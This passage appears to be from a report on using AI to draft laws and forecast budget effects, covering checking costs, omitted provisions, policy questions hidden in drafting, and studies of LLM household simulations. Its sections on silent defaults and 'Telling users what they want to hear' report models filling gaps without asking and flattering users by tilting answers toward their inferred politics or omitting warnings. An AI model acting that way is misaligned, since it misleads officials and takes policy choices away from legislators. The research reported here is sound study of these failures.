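In the fourth row, most of the work falls on whoever has to deal with the mistakes after the bill becomes law. It looks fastest because the two of them together spend only an hour on the bill. It would beat the first row only if the chance of a serious mistake fell below 15 per cent. A good enough model might achieve that for a simple bill, but without legal review nobody would know whether it had.

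House staff already have an option like the one in the fourth row. By April 2025 the drafting office had set up its first "formatting only" track, for people who bring their own text and don't want a lawyer to review it. Burke presented it as a way to save the lawyers' time for clients who want a full review, and did not connect it with AI. The track makes sense for text that a competent lawyer has already drafted, but if a chatbot wrote the text, skipping the legal review removes the step most likely to catch a mistake.

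In the European Parliament case, experts took two days to show that AI had given a member wrong legal advice, according to TechCentral.ie. Suppose such advice saves the member two hours when it is right and takes the lawyers 16 hours to correct when it is wrong. The parliament as a whole then saves time only if more than eight in nine answers are right, but the member saves time even with a wrong answer, at least until someone finds the mistake.

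The harm a mistake can do varies far more than the time spent writing the text. An awkward sentence in an explanatory note does almost no harm, while Estonia lost about €4 million when a human mistake exempted online casinos from tax. A check that lowered the chance of such a mistake by just one percentage point would be worth €40,000, or 400 hours of work at €100 an hour. An office that checks every clause equally will therefore check some too much and others far too little.

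The formula also leaves out the effect on training. Burke told Congress that the experts in an area of law also teach new attorneys to draft in it, and that heavy workloads already limit this teaching. In April 2025, 56 per cent of the office's attorneys had less than ten years' service, up from 40 per cent in 2018. If the experts spend more time repairing AI drafts, they will have less time to train the attorneys who are supposed to catch mistakes later.

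### Wrong text and missing text

How long checking takes also depends on whether the mistake appears in the text. At the New Zealand event, Joanna Clifford of the Department of Conservation said that in the department's early experiments with Copilot, if one internal document set the travel allowance at $50 and another at $40, Copilot would answer $45. A reader who opens either document can see that this is wrong. Checking for such mistakes takes longer in a longer bill, but the job is finite, and software can do much of it by looking up every citation.

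A reviewer can't look up text that is missing. In the bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, every word may be accurate, and a citation checker would find no fault. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know that federal programmes often cover Washington, DC, and tribal nations as well. The time it takes to check for omissions depends on how complicated the subject is, so a two-page bill can take as long as a 20-page one. By Ascher's principle that checking should take less effort than doing the work, an agency should be most reluctant to rely on a finished AI draft where it has to check for omissions.

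Written instructions make part of a draft easier to check. If the instructions exempt small businesses, a reviewer or a second model can look for the exemption in the draft. They don't help with anything their writer forgot to include, and an aide who gave a chatbot one sentence has almost nothing to compare the draft with.

AI can also help drafters find omissions. Jersey's drafters rejected ChatGPT's clauses but found it good at suggesting provisions a drafter might not have thought of. Drafters still have to know the subject well enough to recognise a good suggestion.

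A model could flag in seconds that the bill's definition of "state" omits Washington, DC, but somebody would still have to decide whether the programme should cover the city.

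## How drafting a law settles questions of policy

Supporters of AI drafting want politicians to decide what a law should do and AI to write it down. That works only if the politicians, or officials acting for them, finish deciding before the writing starts. The British government's invented case about fizzy pineapple drinks is a good test because it is simple. The department wants only annual sales reports, and its instructions fill just eight short paragraphs, but the drafter still raises more than a dozen questions.

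### What the pineapple instructions left open

Some points in the drafter's note have a right answer. The department asked for "soft drink" to have the same meaning as in the Finance Act 2017. The drafter used a shorter definition and said it matches part of the act's definition, which anyone can check by reading the act. The note in *Legislative drafting* also contains two small errors. It places the turnover test in paragraph 6 of the instructions when it is in paragraph 7, and the penalty in paragraph 5 when it is in paragraph 6. Software could find both errors immediately.

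On other points the department probably knew what it meant but did not make it clear. For example, it said the duty should apply only in relation to England. That could mean that businesses must report only their sales in England, or that businesses operating in England must report their sales elsewhere too. An official who knows the policy can settle this with a short email.

The remaining questions had no answer yet, because nobody in the department seems to have considered them. Whoever answers them makes policy.

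| Question | What the first draft does | What a different answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Do sales to other businesses count? | Counts them along with sales to the public | Wholesalers would not have to report |
| Does artificial pineapple flavour count? | Counts it | Only drinks that contain pineapple would count, as the health studies might suggest |
| Whose turnover decides who is exempt? | Looks only at the business that sells the drinks | Counting all of a seller's businesses would catch more sellers |
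| Will a £2,000 maximum penalty deter a large firm? | Keeps the £2,000 | A percentage of turnover would cost large firms much more |
| Can a seller appeal against a penalty? | Provides no appeal | Sellers could challenge the regulator |

Whether to include wholesalers is a question of policy, though it looks technical. The drafter suggests leaving them out, since the department wants to know about the general public. Including them would also count many cans twice, once when a wholesaler sells them to a shop and again when the shop sells them to a customer. But shops with a turnover below £1 million don't have to report, so without the wholesalers the regulator would learn nothing about what those shops sell. The department has to decide which flaw in its figures matters less, and it can't settle that by following rules of drafting.

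The definition of turnover determines which businesses must report. Suppose a cinema company takes £20 million from tickets and £800,000 from its snack bars, while a grocer takes £1.1 million. The first draft could exempt the cinema company, by counting only its snack-bar sales, and make the grocer report.

The instructions on the penalty were clear, but the drafter queried them because a large business might prefer to pay £2,000 and ignore the duty. A maximum of 0.2 per cent of turnover would still be £2,000 for the smallest business that has to report, but it would be £2 million for a chain with a turnover of £1 billion.

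It can be hard to tell an unclear instruction from a missing decision. The department wrote that the duty should apply only if "the business in question" has a turnover of at least £1 million. If it had a rule in mind for companies with several lines of business, the drafter only has to find out that rule. If it had never thought about such companies, its answer to the drafter will be a new decision, even though both sides may treat it as a clarification.

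Policy and wording are different questions, but a department can't settle all of the policy before a drafter starts on the wording. The introduction to *Legislative drafting* describes rigorous analysis of the policy as a bigger part of the drafter's job than finding the right words. Jessica de Mounteney, who heads the British drafting office, told the journalist Suzannah Brecknell that when something is very difficult to draft, the policy doesn't make sense. A language model can produce a smooth clause for almost any policy, so a department that relies on one may lose that warning.

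Human drafters fill gaps too. The pineapple drafter added a two-month deadline for the annual reports and a power to let the regulator specify their form, though nobody had asked for either. But the drafter listed the additions and assumptions in a covering note, so the department could reject them. Officials also do much more than fill gaps, so politicians have never quite been the only people deciding policy. Page (2011), in *The civil servant as legislator*, studied four teams of British civil servants preparing bills and found that they helped to initiate policies as well as develop them, and in some cases helped to get them into a party's manifesto.

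### Roy Lee's lists of questions

Roy Lee, who drafts laws in Guernsey, had a language model write a law banning XL Bully dogs. The draft looked credible and Lee found no obvious errors, but he realised that a drafter can check only what a model has written, "not what it had omitted". *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of contract clauses written by small models, found that one missing consumer safeguard could outweigh otherwise polished drafting.

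Lee therefore tried using models to find the questions that a law has to answer. The results appear in *The Loophole* (2025), the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal for legislative drafters. The first experiment concerned a law on citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would advise on a national climate plan. Lee asked 12 models which "policy questions and micro-policy questions" a drafter would need to resolve before writing the law, then asked each model if there were any more. Lee combined the answers, left out anything that didn't seem to merit a provision, and was left with 71 topics.

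The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, found 42 of them, or 59 per cent, and the worst found 25. In a second experiment, on introducing a sales tax, Lee used 11 models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 again found the most, 52 of 71 topics, and the worst model found 17. These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones would find. The advice to use several models may well have held up better, since even the best one missed many topics that others found.

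Lee turned the topics on assemblies into 65 questions, including who sets an assembly's agenda, whether its members are paid, and what happens when its recommendations conflict with existing policy. The sales tax list includes whether food and medicine should be exempt and when a shop should pay the tax on a gift card. A drafter who answered these questions alone would be making many policy decisions.

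The work on assemblies took about 15 hours, or two working days, not counting the time spent scoring the models. About 15 years earlier, Lee had needed about six weeks to compile a similar list for a postal law. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ and Lee did not also research assemblies or sales tax in the old way as a control. The lack of a control also means nobody knows whether the lists are complete. The 71 topics on assemblies are only those that at least one model mentioned, so the best model's share of all relevant topics could be well below 59 per cent.

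Ecologists compare two independent samples to estimate how many animals they have missed, and a drafting office could do something similar. If two models list 40 topics each and 32 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The two lists together contain 48, which suggests that about two are missing. The estimate will be too low if the models tend to miss the same topics, as they may if they were trained on much of the same text. Comparing a model's list with an experienced drafter's would be a better check.

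### What fills a gap when nobody asks

Lee got questions because Lee asked for them, but someone who asks for a draft usually gets one without being asked anything first. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

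All ten models are now old, but Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found much the same with newer systems on a task closer to legislative research. They tested three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports, on questions from which they had removed details such as the place or period. The agents mostly failed to detect the omissions, and when one did, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. The reports met the user's needs less well, but their citations were just as accurate. A legislator could likewise receive a well-sourced draft of the wrong law, and checking the sources would not reveal the mistake.

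A silent default is a choice that a model makes without telling anyone. Ramiro Rosário's 49-word prompt for Porto Alegre's water meter ordinance was too short to settle every detail of a complete bill, so ChatGPT must have supplied many of them. Such details can come from precedent, what the user seems to want, or the model's own leanings.

Precedent is often a good guide. A model asked to draft the pineapple clause might well add a right of appeal because so many laws with penalties have one, and the British drafter thought Parliament would expect it. But the most common provision is not always the one a particular country needs. Lucau and Voicu conclude from their Romanian test that a model's ignorance of local politics is a greater risk to legislators than any stable ideology. In an example from *Sci2Pol* (2025), a small model wrote a policy brief on a paper about paying for removing carbon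 from the air. The brief said the paper endorsed public ownership and progressive tax swaps, which the paper had not proposed.

The choices a model makes when a request leaves something out can also change from one draft to the next. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements that a user might leave unstated. Models often guessed them correctly, but not consistently, and the guesses were more likely to fail after a developer updated the model. A ministry could send the same request in March and September and find a right of appeal in only one of the drafts. Putting every requirement into one long prompt did not solve the problem, because the models then followed the instructions less well.

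*Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with formal solvers on whether a conclusion follows from a legal text. The language models' most common error was to add an assumption and say that the conclusion followed when the text left the matter open. The solvers, which reason by explicit rules, made the opposite mistake and often returned no definite answer. That result is less convenient, but it shows a drafter where the text still needs a decision.

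### Telling users what they want to hear

A model can infer a user's politics from their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They worded each question in two ways, using terms such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for models with openly available weights and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Drafting instructions normally use the government's vocabulary, so they can influence the details of a draft without anyone intending it.

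Telling the model who is asking has a larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models. On 500 questions that strongly divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70 to 77 per cent of the time. That figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

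On the researchers' main measure, the models' shift to the right was about eight times as large as their shift to the left, partly because they had less room to move left. When the researchers asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Part of what looks like a model's own opinion may therefore be a guess about what the user wants to hear.

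Flattery is hardest to detect when the model leaves something out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as flattery when a model omits a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. The pineapple drafter told the department that its £2,000 penalty might not work. A flattering model would have written an identical clause without the warning.

There is good evidence that flattery by AI does less harm than one might expect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI's advice favoured considerations that supported what people already leaned towards, but on average it moved them away from their initial leanings because it also included points they hadn't considered. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect. The result is encouraging for officials who ask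 for advice, but less reassuring for those who ask only for a clause, since a clause need not mention the considerations.

### Leanings in budgets and policy advice

Several studies have looked for a model's own priorities by giving it a policy decision and little guidance. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, had GPT-4o mini play a minister or central banker and rate proposals from 0 to 100. Each of five policies came with a high or low forecast for each of seven outcomes, such as growth and inflation, which made 640 scenarios (5 × 2⁷). Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, for 64,000 ratings.

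High unemployment lowered the rating by about 16 points, and high inequality or environmental harm by about 14 each. Higher growth raised it by only 3. Unemployment also had the largest effect on the ratings of four other models of that generation, which were tested on one of the policies. These weights depend partly on the size of the changes tested. High growth was only 1.5 percentage points above low growth, and a larger gap might have moved the ratings more. The models are also old. But Chupilkin had not specified how much any outcome should matter, so the weights must have come from something other than his instructions.

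Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model divided each country's budget six times, for 48 budgets in total. The models allocated an average of 15 per cent to pensions in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in real European budgets. They allocated about four times the real share to housing and about twice the real share to employment. A government that adopted such a budget would have to cut pensions by roughly two-thirds.

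The prompt may explain some of this, since it mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, although it also mentioned the ageing population. The layout of the task probably mattered too. It had 72 budget headings, of which five concerned pensions, seven housing and seven employment. A model that gave every heading the same amount would spend 7 per cent on pensions and about 10 per cent on each of the other two, which would also lower the share for pensions and raise the shares for housing and employment. A finance ministry that asked a model to fill in such a table could therefore shape the budget just by deciding how many rows to give each subject.

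Using existing spending as the default would avoid sudden cuts but favour whoever benefits from the present budget. No way of filling the gaps is neutral, so a ministry needs to know which one the model used. A model's ideological leanings can also affect the forecasts behind a budget. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* that 17 of 20 models predicted economic effects more accurately when the true result favoured government intervention.

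A model can be biased without favouring a political party. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments by GPT-5 mini on 558 proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Of the model's claims, 86 per cent requested changes and only 5 per cent opposed the rule, whereas 30 per cent of the public's claims opposed it. Procedure was the basis for 60 per cent of the model's claims and values for under 5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent of the public's claims that were based on values. An agency could get many useful corrections from such a model, but few objections that the rule was unjust or unnecessary.

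### Gaps that legislators leave on purpose

Some gaps in a bill are part of the compromise behind it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that when a text can be read in several ways, legislators can each vote for it with their preferred reading in mind. Suppose two parties agree that landlords must give "reasonable" notice before an eviction, but one has two weeks in mind and the other two months. A model that replaces "reasonable" with "30 days" removes the ambiguity that let both parties support the bill.

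A better model might still make this mistake. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses judges who ask a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. The term may have no single correct meaning, although critics usually worry that the chatbot will get it wrong. A rule banning vehicles from a park may leave open whether an ambulance counts. Likewise, nobody can work out how many days "reasonable" notice requires by reading more law, because the legislators didn't agree on a number.

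Manfred Kohler, who has worked on European Union legislation for many years, thinks vague laws do more harm than good. In the same issue of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal, he lists dozens of questions left open by a one-sentence EU rule that businesses may sell only "safe products". They include whether a hazard becomes significant at odds of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and whether a hair-removal laser must be safe when a child plays with it as a toy gun. Courts can take decades to settle such questions, and until then different judges may answer them differently.

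That is a strong argument for asking the questions before the law passes, but legislators may still have reason to leave some for an agency or a court to answer. A drafting tool that always makes text more precise would take away that choice.

### Asking instead of guessing

AI could follow the pineapple drafter's example and send each clause with a note listing its assumptions, the alternatives and anything it added. Su and Cardie's results suggest that models can spot many of the gaps but usually need to be told to look for them. A drafting office could therefore require a list of open questions with every AI draft.

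Stating an assumption helps only if someone reads it and replies before the draft goes any further. When Wen and colleagues' agents stated an assumption and carried on, the quality of their answers usually fell by more than when they noticed no problem, perhaps because those requests were more ambiguous. No user had a chance to correct the agents.

Giving a model test cases may also work better than asking it whether a text is clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much readers disagree when they apply it to difficult cases. Language models can invent the cases and play the readers. In one subject area, the simulated results correlated well with those of real people. The method distinguished policies written to be clear from those written to be contentious, while asking a model directly for an ambiguity rating did not. A drafter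 could use the method to discover that readers disagree about the ambulance, and then ask the legislators whether they want to settle it.

A list of questions answers much of the objection to AI drafting because it returns choices to people with the authority to make them, but it returns only the choices on the list. In the prompts, Lee also assumed that the country would have citizens' assemblies and a sales tax, and neither list includes the question of whether it should. The comments in *DOCKET* suggest that models may be slow to raise that question even when nobody has ruled it out.

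The way a model presents its questions matters too. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people divided a public budget after talking to a model with a hidden liberal or conservative bias. Their allocations moved towards the model's bias whichever party they supported. An official who receives each question with a recommended answer may be influenced in the same way. As with a list of options, officials can reduce that influence by giving their own answers before they ask for the model's.

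It also matters who answers the questions. The pineapple note went to the department's lawyers, and officials would normally settle most of it without consulting a minister. That is reasonable for a reporting deadline but harder to defend for a rule on who bears the cost of the law. If AI makes it easy to produce 65 questions for every bill, busy officials may have a model answer them too, and the model's defaults will again decide the policy. The list would at least record which answers came from a model, which a draft that doesn't flag its choices fails to do.

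Lee also noticed a drawback of the faster method. After two days' work, Lee had a long list of questions for the client but was "not much wiser", having skipped the papers and foreign laws that a drafter would once have read. Someone who has read nothing about sales taxes will struggle to judge the answers to those questions. An office that adopts the method may have to spend part of the time it saves on reading.

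## What AI can predict about the effects of a law or budget

A government could answer every question on Roy Lee's list about a sales tax and still not know how much the tax would raise. Officials estimate revenue with economic models, most of which don't use language models. AI can speed up this modelling and may improve parts of it.

### A tax rise worked through by hand

The standard tool for taxes and benefits is microsimulation. Analysts take a sample of households, with details of each one's income and family, and weight each household by the number of similar households it represents. A program calculates what each household pays under the present and proposed rules, multiplies the difference by the household's weight, and adds up the results.

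Suppose a country taxes household income above $20,000 at 20 per cent and is considering raising the rate to 25 per cent. Its sample contains four households.

| Household income | Households represented | Tax at 20% | Tax at 25% | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 2 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30,000 | 3 million | $2,000 | $2,500 | $1.5 billion |
| $60,000 | 3 million | $8,000 | $10,000 | $6 billion |
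| $120,000 | 1 million | $20,000 | $25,000 | $5 billion |

If nobody changes their behaviour, the tax rise brings in $12.5 billion. The table also shows that the richest million households, a ninth of the total, pay 40 per cent of that money.

But people now keep 75 cents of each extra dollar they earn instead of 80, so some will work less or look for more deductions. Suppose the households that pay the tax report 2.5 per cent less income. The $60,000 household now reports $58,500 and pays $9,625, and the gain for the whole country falls to $10.1 billion. If they reported 5 per cent less, the gain would fall to $7.6 billion, and at about 13 per cent less it would disappear.

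A computer can do this arithmetic instantly for 100,000 households. The 2.5 per cent is harder to get, because analysts have to estimate it from how people reacted to earlier tax changes.

Official forecasters also consider the effect on the wider economy. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) separates a policy's direct effects on the public finances from its indirect effects through economic activity. The OBR estimates part of the indirect effect with a fiscal multiplier, which measures how much a package of policies changes total demand. If the tax rise leaves households with $10 billion less, shops sell less and the government loses some of the new revenue. The OBR usually assumes this effect fades over a few years as businesses adjust. Published estimates of multipliers vary widely.

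### How accurate official forecasts have been

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compares its projections with actual results every year. It makes the projections below several months before the fiscal year starts and later adjusts them for new laws.

| Fiscal year | Revenue projection | Spending projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% too low | 5% too low |
| 2023 | 11% too high | 9% too low |
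| 2024 | 1% too low | 6% too low |
| 2025 | 6% too low | 2% too low |

The last row comes from CBO (2026), *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, and the others from its reports on fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 1983, CBO's projections have missed revenue by an average of about 6 per cent and spending by about 3 per cent.

Better forecasting could not have removed all of CBO's 2025 error. CBO projected $76 billion from customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion because the administration raised tariffs after the projection. By agreement with Congress's budget committees, CBO leaves out changes that the administration has not clearly and officially announced. An AI system that foresaw the tariffs and included them in its projection would have been more accurate but would have broken this rule.

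British forecasters have had the same difficulty. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) also assumes in its forecasts that stated policy will continue. In March 2024 it expected the government to borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but the government borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts came in as forecast, but spending was much higher, partly because inflation and interest rates stayed high and partly because the government decided that autumn to give departments more money.

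A budget forecast can be off by much more than the estimate of one policy's effect. If every income in the invented country turned out 6 per cent higher than expected, the forecast of revenue at the old rate would be $4.7 billion too low. The estimate of what the tax rise adds, before any change in behaviour, would be only $1.2 billion too low, because much of the error cancels out when analysts subtract the forecast at the old rate from the forecast at the new one.

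The estimate for a single policy is harder to check. Once a tax has gone up, nobody can observe what revenue would have been without the rise. CBO's accuracy reports therefore mix errors in its estimates for new laws with all its other errors. In Britain, some analysts argued that the OBR used multipliers that were too low when it assessed the 2010 spending cuts. The OBR examined this in several reports between 2012 and 2017 and found limited evidence for the criticism, but a lot of uncertainty.

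### Turning a law into code

Before a microsimulation can run, somebody has to translate the law into a program. The invented tax needs one line:

tax = 0.25 × max(0, income − 20,000)

Modelling a real tax and benefit system takes thousands of lines of code, which analysts have to revise whenever the law changes. A language model can draft this code from the text of a bill, so legislators could see estimates while they are still debating its clauses. Kazakhstan plans a module for modelling the consequences of bills as part of its AI platform, according to Qazinform.

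Mistakes in the code are fairly easy to catch. A model might charge 25 per cent on a household's whole income once that income passes $20,000, so that the $30,000 household pays $7,500 when it should pay $2,500. An analyst who works out the tax for a few households by hand will notice the error. This makes coding a good task for AI under Ascher's verification principle.

The code can still contain a choice that the bill left open. If the bill doesn't specify whether "income" includes child benefit, the code has to either count it or leave it out, and the estimate will depend on that choice.

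### What finance ministries use AI for

South Korea's Ministry of Planning and Budget has announced five AI services (Yang, 2026, *Ministry of Planning and Budget to deploy AI for budget drafting*). The most ambitious is a budget assistant, a language model trained on past budget requests and programme descriptions. The ministry aims for full deployment in May 2027 (The Korea Times, *Budget ministry turns to AI to help steer fiscal planning*).

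Russian deputy finance minister Nikolai Begchin said in November 2026 that the ministry already used AI to consider agencies' requests for spending lines and to forecast revenue, according to the magazine Expert. The forecasting is probably still limited, since the newspaper Vedomosti reported in October that an official policy document listed AI models for federal revenue as planned. The news site Lenta.ru reported that AI had also helped assign budget codes to planned activities.

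The other examples come from the OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), except for one, which comes from a list of AI uses released by Australia's Department of Finance.

| Country | Steps that use AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Finding possible cuts, analysing economic statistics, monitoring costly bills, outlining reports | Planned to start by the end of 2026; budget assistant to follow |
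| Russia | Reviewing spending requests, assigning budget codes, forecasting revenue | Some use already; wider use planned for the next budget cycle |
| Australia | Projecting veterans' lifetime benefits to cost policies; reviewing and drafting budget proposals | Veterans' model used for costings; drafting on the finance department's list |
| France | Spotting municipalities in financial difficulty | Trial on 2,500 municipalities in 2022 |
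| Sweden | Showing which data drive a machine-learning forecast | Developed by the financial management authority |

Most of these steps are research support, though some come close to choosing policy. *Budget ministry to start early review of 2028 spending cuts* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Korea's budget ministry was due to start looking for cuts for its 2028 budget in November 2026, with AI assistants reviewing candidates and comparing foreign cases. The 2027 proposal already contained 88 cuts worth 44.2 trillion won, or $33.4 billion. *예산자료 검색·통계 분석 자동화…기획처 'AI 업무혁신' 시동* (김, 2026) reports that the ministry also wants AI to search for similar or duplicate programmes. Software can establish that two programmes pay for the same training course, but whether one of them is waste depends on who would lose a place if it closed.

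The French trial shows why a new forecasting method's predictions need to be checked against later results. The model classified about 40 per cent of the municipalities, or roughly 1,000, as being in financial difficulty, including about 170 that the previous algorithm had not flagged. The new model may be better at finding trouble, or it may raise more false alarms. Officials would have to see how the 170 fared to know which.

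Machine learning can produce more accurate economic forecasts than traditional methods, but the OECD warns that the most accurate models are "black boxes" whose calculations people can't fully understand. This matters in a budget because political parties argue over the forecast. An opposition party would find it harder to dispute a million numbers inside a neural network than a single assumption, such as a 2.5 per cent fall in reported income. Sweden's tool helps by showing how much each piece of data affects the prediction, though it doesn't show what causes the outcome.

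### Asking a model to forecast an experiment

Experiments are a good test of whether AI can predict a policy's effects, because a control group shows what would have happened without the policy. The test works only if the results were not in the model's training data. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy on the outcomes of 276 experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model may have been trained on them.

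Vivalt (2026) reduced this problem in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt gave such plans to six models without internet access, asked them to predict the size of each effect, and compared their predictions with the results in papers first released after each model's cut-off date. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

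The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people differ. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, the median error would be about 5 points.

Many policies have small effects, so a forecaster who always predicted no effect would also often be close. Vivalt therefore compared average squared errors, which count large misses more heavily. GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The model's error was about 39 per cent lower than that of predicting the average effect.

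The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Predictions with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. A finance ministry could use these ranges to decide where a trial would be worth the money.

These results apply to carefully described policies. The models tended to do better with longer plans, and a minister's one-sentence idea gives them much less to work with. Most of the papers also reported randomised trials, which usually affect a limited group and leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged. A training course may help 500 people get jobs partly by putting them ahead of other applicants. If the government trains 500,000 people, many of them will compete with each other.

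### Simulated households

Researchers can have a model simulate each household instead of asking it for the overall effect. In *TaxAgent* (2025), each language-model agent represents one household. It receives data on taxes, prices and the job market, and replies with how much the household wants to work and spend. Ordinary software combines the replies and updates the economy. Every quarter, the agent reviews its past decisions before it makes new ones. If such agents behaved like people, researchers could use them to estimate the figure assumed to be 2.5 per cent in the invented tax example.

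*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models predict what real households do next or how they answer survey questions. Each model received information from six US surveys, including the households' past behaviour. Some of the 32 tasks concerned reactions to a change, such as the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments or the loss of a job.

On the numerical tasks about such changes, the best language model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an error 13.6 per cent smaller than a forecast in which nobody reacts. An older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees had an error about 21 per cent smaller than that forecast, but the researchers had trained it on other households' reactions to the same kind of change. No such data exist for a policy nobody has tried, so a language model's smaller improvement may be more useful there.

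The models also made some large mistakes. One survey asked people how much of a permanent 10 per cent rise in income they would spend or donate. The median household said 5 per cent, while three leading models predicted 30 to 40 per cent. A household earning $60,000 would then spend or donate $300 of the extra $6,000, rather than the $1,800 to $2,400 the models predicted. A ministry that relied on the models would expect a tax cut to raise consumer spending much more than the survey suggests. The households were answering a hypothetical question, though, so the models' predictions may be closer than the survey answers to what people would really do.

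The models' error on unemployment is harder to excuse. In one task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the leading models predicted this for 94 to 100 per cent of them. This can happen even when the guess about each person is reasonable. If every worker has a 55 per cent chance of staying unemployed, "still unemployed" is the best single guess for each of them, but adding up those guesses puts 100 per cent of them out of work. A budget for unemployment benefits based on that total would be far too large. Analysts should therefore ask the models for probabilities and check that the totals match real data.

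*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language-model agents give less weight to losses and future rewards than people do. If current models still do this, a simulation of a pension scheme could underestimate how many people would save.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation can match people's answers closely and still get a policy's effect wrong. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 50 out of 100, and 52 after they read a leaflet. A simulation predicts 53 without the leaflet and 50 with it. Both predictions are within three points of the real scores, but the simulation predicts that the leaflet lowers support by three points, when it actually raises support by two.

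Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in an experiment on climate change. The experiment tested 11 ways of influencing people's beliefs and behaviour, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Li and Ji had three small models from 2024 and 2025 imitate each participant. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7 per cent larger than those of simple statistical methods fitted to human data, but their errors in predicting the effects of the 11 approaches were about twice as large as those of the statistical methods.

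Making the simulated people more realistic often made predictions of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models answers from similar respondents, the models predicted individual answers better, but their errors in predicting effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. In one case, the error rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale.

This is partly because the models' simulated participants acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Among the real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among one model's simulated participants, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A government that tested an information campaign on them might overestimate how much changing people's beliefs would change their behavior. Newer models may do better,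 but officials can't tell from how realistic the simulated people sound.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike, which can make effects look too large. Researchers often report an effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If a message raises the average score by 5 points and real people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.25. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of only 4, the same 5-point increase gives an effect of 1.25.

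To correct this, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, built Chiron, a model trained partly on artificial respondents whose answers matched the averages and spread reported in experiments. On 15 experiments excluded from its training, Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. On the 25 effects whose size the researchers could compare, its average error was 0.22, against at least 1.25 for general-purpose models.

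Chiron's error is still larger than the effects of many policies. GPT-6 Astra's average error in Vivalt's test was 0.098, although the two studies used different experiments, and dividing by too small a spread worsened the general-purpose models' scores in Chiron's test. Officials who want to know a policy's effect should probably ask a good model directly before building an artificial population.

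### When a new rule changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to distrust forecasts of a policy change that are based on past behaviour. People make decisions with the current rules in mind, so patterns in the data partly reflect those rules. If the government changes the rules, the patterns may change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

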